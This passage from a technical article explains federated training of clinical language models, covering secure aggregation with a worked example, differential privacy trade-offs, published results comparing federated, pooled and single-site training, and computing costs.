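Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, and one hospital adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals' updates to one parameter are 4, 1 and 7. The first and second hospitals share the number 20, the second and third share 50, and the first and third share 30.

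| Hospital | True update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 20 + 30 = 54 |
| Second | 1 | 1 − 20 + 50 = 31 |
| Third | 7 | 7 − 50 − 30 = −73 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

The server gets the correct total but can't infer anything useful from the individual numbers if the secrets are random enough. Bossy and colleagues used a more elaborate protocol that combines encrypted computation with computation split among several parties. The protocol added negligible computing time.

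With only two hospitals, secure aggregation can't hide either one's update from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the total. In a larger federation, all but one of the hospitals could work together to find the remaining hospital's update in the same way.

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the institutions' updates, but it doesn't change the final model. A model that would complete Ms. Dallimore's note without secure aggregation will still do so with it.

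### Adding differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the final model reveals, and a federation can choose a record, a patient or a whole institution as the privacy unit.

To protect individual records or patients, each hospital can run DP-SGD on its own notes and add the noise before sending its update. The guarantee then also limits what the server and the other hospitals can learn from the updates. The privacy accounting has to cover every local pass in every round. Each hospital's guarantee covers only its own records, so someone treated at two hospitals that each guarantee ε = 2 per patient has a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 4.

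Suppose ten hospitals combine their clipped gradients after every training step. If the server can see each hospital's total, each hospital must add the full amount of noise, and the sum has √10 (about 3.2) times the noise that a single pooled dataset would need. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each hospital can add less than a third as much noise. The hospitals must then trust each other to add their share, and they must communicate after every step instead of once per pass over the data.

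Federation also lets differentially private training use data from more people. Under McKenna and colleagues' scaling laws for training from scratch, this allows a much smaller ε at a similar loss.

Protecting a whole institution is much harder. The server would clip each hospital's entire update to a maximum length C, then add enough noise to hide whether that hospital took part. If a federation of ten trains 42 million LoRA parameters with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the averaged update is about 650 times as long as C, while the update without noise can't be longer than C. In VaultGemma's training, the noise was about 4% as long as C because the batches were so large. The federation would need about 170,000 hospitals to match that. This kind of privacy is better suited to federations of phones, which may have millions of participants.

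Clinical federations have mostly avoided formal privacy guarantees. *Fed-XLM-R*, a study of triage for mental health messages, cites a review that found no such guarantees in most federated health systems. Bossy and colleagues left out DP-SGD because it would have required major changes to their training pipeline. They found that clipping gradients without adding noise reduced memorization and improved accuracy, while adding random noise to the model's weights did not improve the trade-off between memorization and accuracy.

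### Federated, pooled and single-site training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on clinical notes in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*. They developed Fed-MedLoRA, in which hospitals exchange only LoRA parameters, and a second version that also adjusts the averaging for differences between sites. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to find medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in notes, and the relations between them. The results below are strict F1 scores for the second version.

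On intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, federated training across two sites scored 0.850, almost matching pooled training at 0.856. With three sites, federated training scored 0.803 and pooled training 0.840. The third site lowered both scores, probably because its notes and labels differed from the others. The federated score fell more because federated training had to average conflicting updates.

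In the three-site experiment, models trained at a single site scored an average of 0.775 on the same notes. Comparing the federated model with this average probably exaggerates what a hospital would gain by joining, because the team tested each model on notes from all the sites, including those where it wasn't trained. A hospital that cares only about its own patients would want to compare the federated model with one trained on its own notes.

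The gain is clearer for a hospital with almost no labelled data. On a small set of notes from Yale New Haven Health, which took no part in training, the three-site federated model scored 0.730, compared with 0.733 for the pooled model and 0.397 for Llama without fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also split the same training notes among up to ten simulated sites. Federated training with a one-billion-parameter model almost matched pooled training up to five sites. At ten, it was 3.9% worse at finding medical terms and 7.5% worse at identifying relations. Each site had fewer notes as the number of sites grew, so the test measures the performance lost by splitting data, not the benefit of adding more.

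Burkhart and colleagues used much more data, 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems in Chicago and Boston, but trained their models on coded events instead of notes. Federated averaging came close to pooled training. However, pooling helped little when each system had plenty of data. With five passes over the data, pooling raised the average AUROC for 12 outcomes from 0.810 to 0.816. Federated models had the clearest advantage over local models at sites with few patients, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples.

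Models lost 0.025 in AUROC on average when moved to a different health system, so some of what they had learned was specific to one institution. This weakens the assumption that other hospitals' records can replace repeated passes over a hospital's own. A large hospital might therefore accept some repetition of its own records to keep that local knowledge, while a small one has more to gain from replacing repeated passes with other hospitals' data.

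### Computing and coordination

Exchanging full models would be impractical for many hospitals, because each site would have to send and receive a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, about 30 GB each way. In the two-site experiment, Fed-MedLoRA transmitted 1.25 GB per round in total, compared with 239 GB for full fine-tuning. Training needed about 14 GB of graphics memory and seven hours of processor time, which a single consumer graphics card can provide. A one-billion-parameter model needed only about 2 GB, but its F1 was around 3% lower for medical terms and up to 7% lower for relations.

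Coordination is harder to reduce. Burkhart and colleagues had to convert all three systems' records to a shared format and apply a common vocabulary before training. Notes need less conversion than coded records, but hospitals still differ in their templates, abbreviations and labels. Boutros (2026) also warns of operational complexity and unexpected differences in accuracy in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Some of the work decreases after the first few exchanges. In the intensive-care study, most of the gain from federation came within five to ten rounds.

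Another design needs less computation because it doesn't train the language model. In *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), each hospital uses the same frozen model to turn its notes into lists of numbers, and the hospitals jointly train only a small classifier that assigns diagnosis codes. The classifier can't continue a patient's note because it produces only codes. The language model also learns nothing from the notes, so this design works only when the hospitals need a specific prediction, not a model that can write or interpret clinical text.
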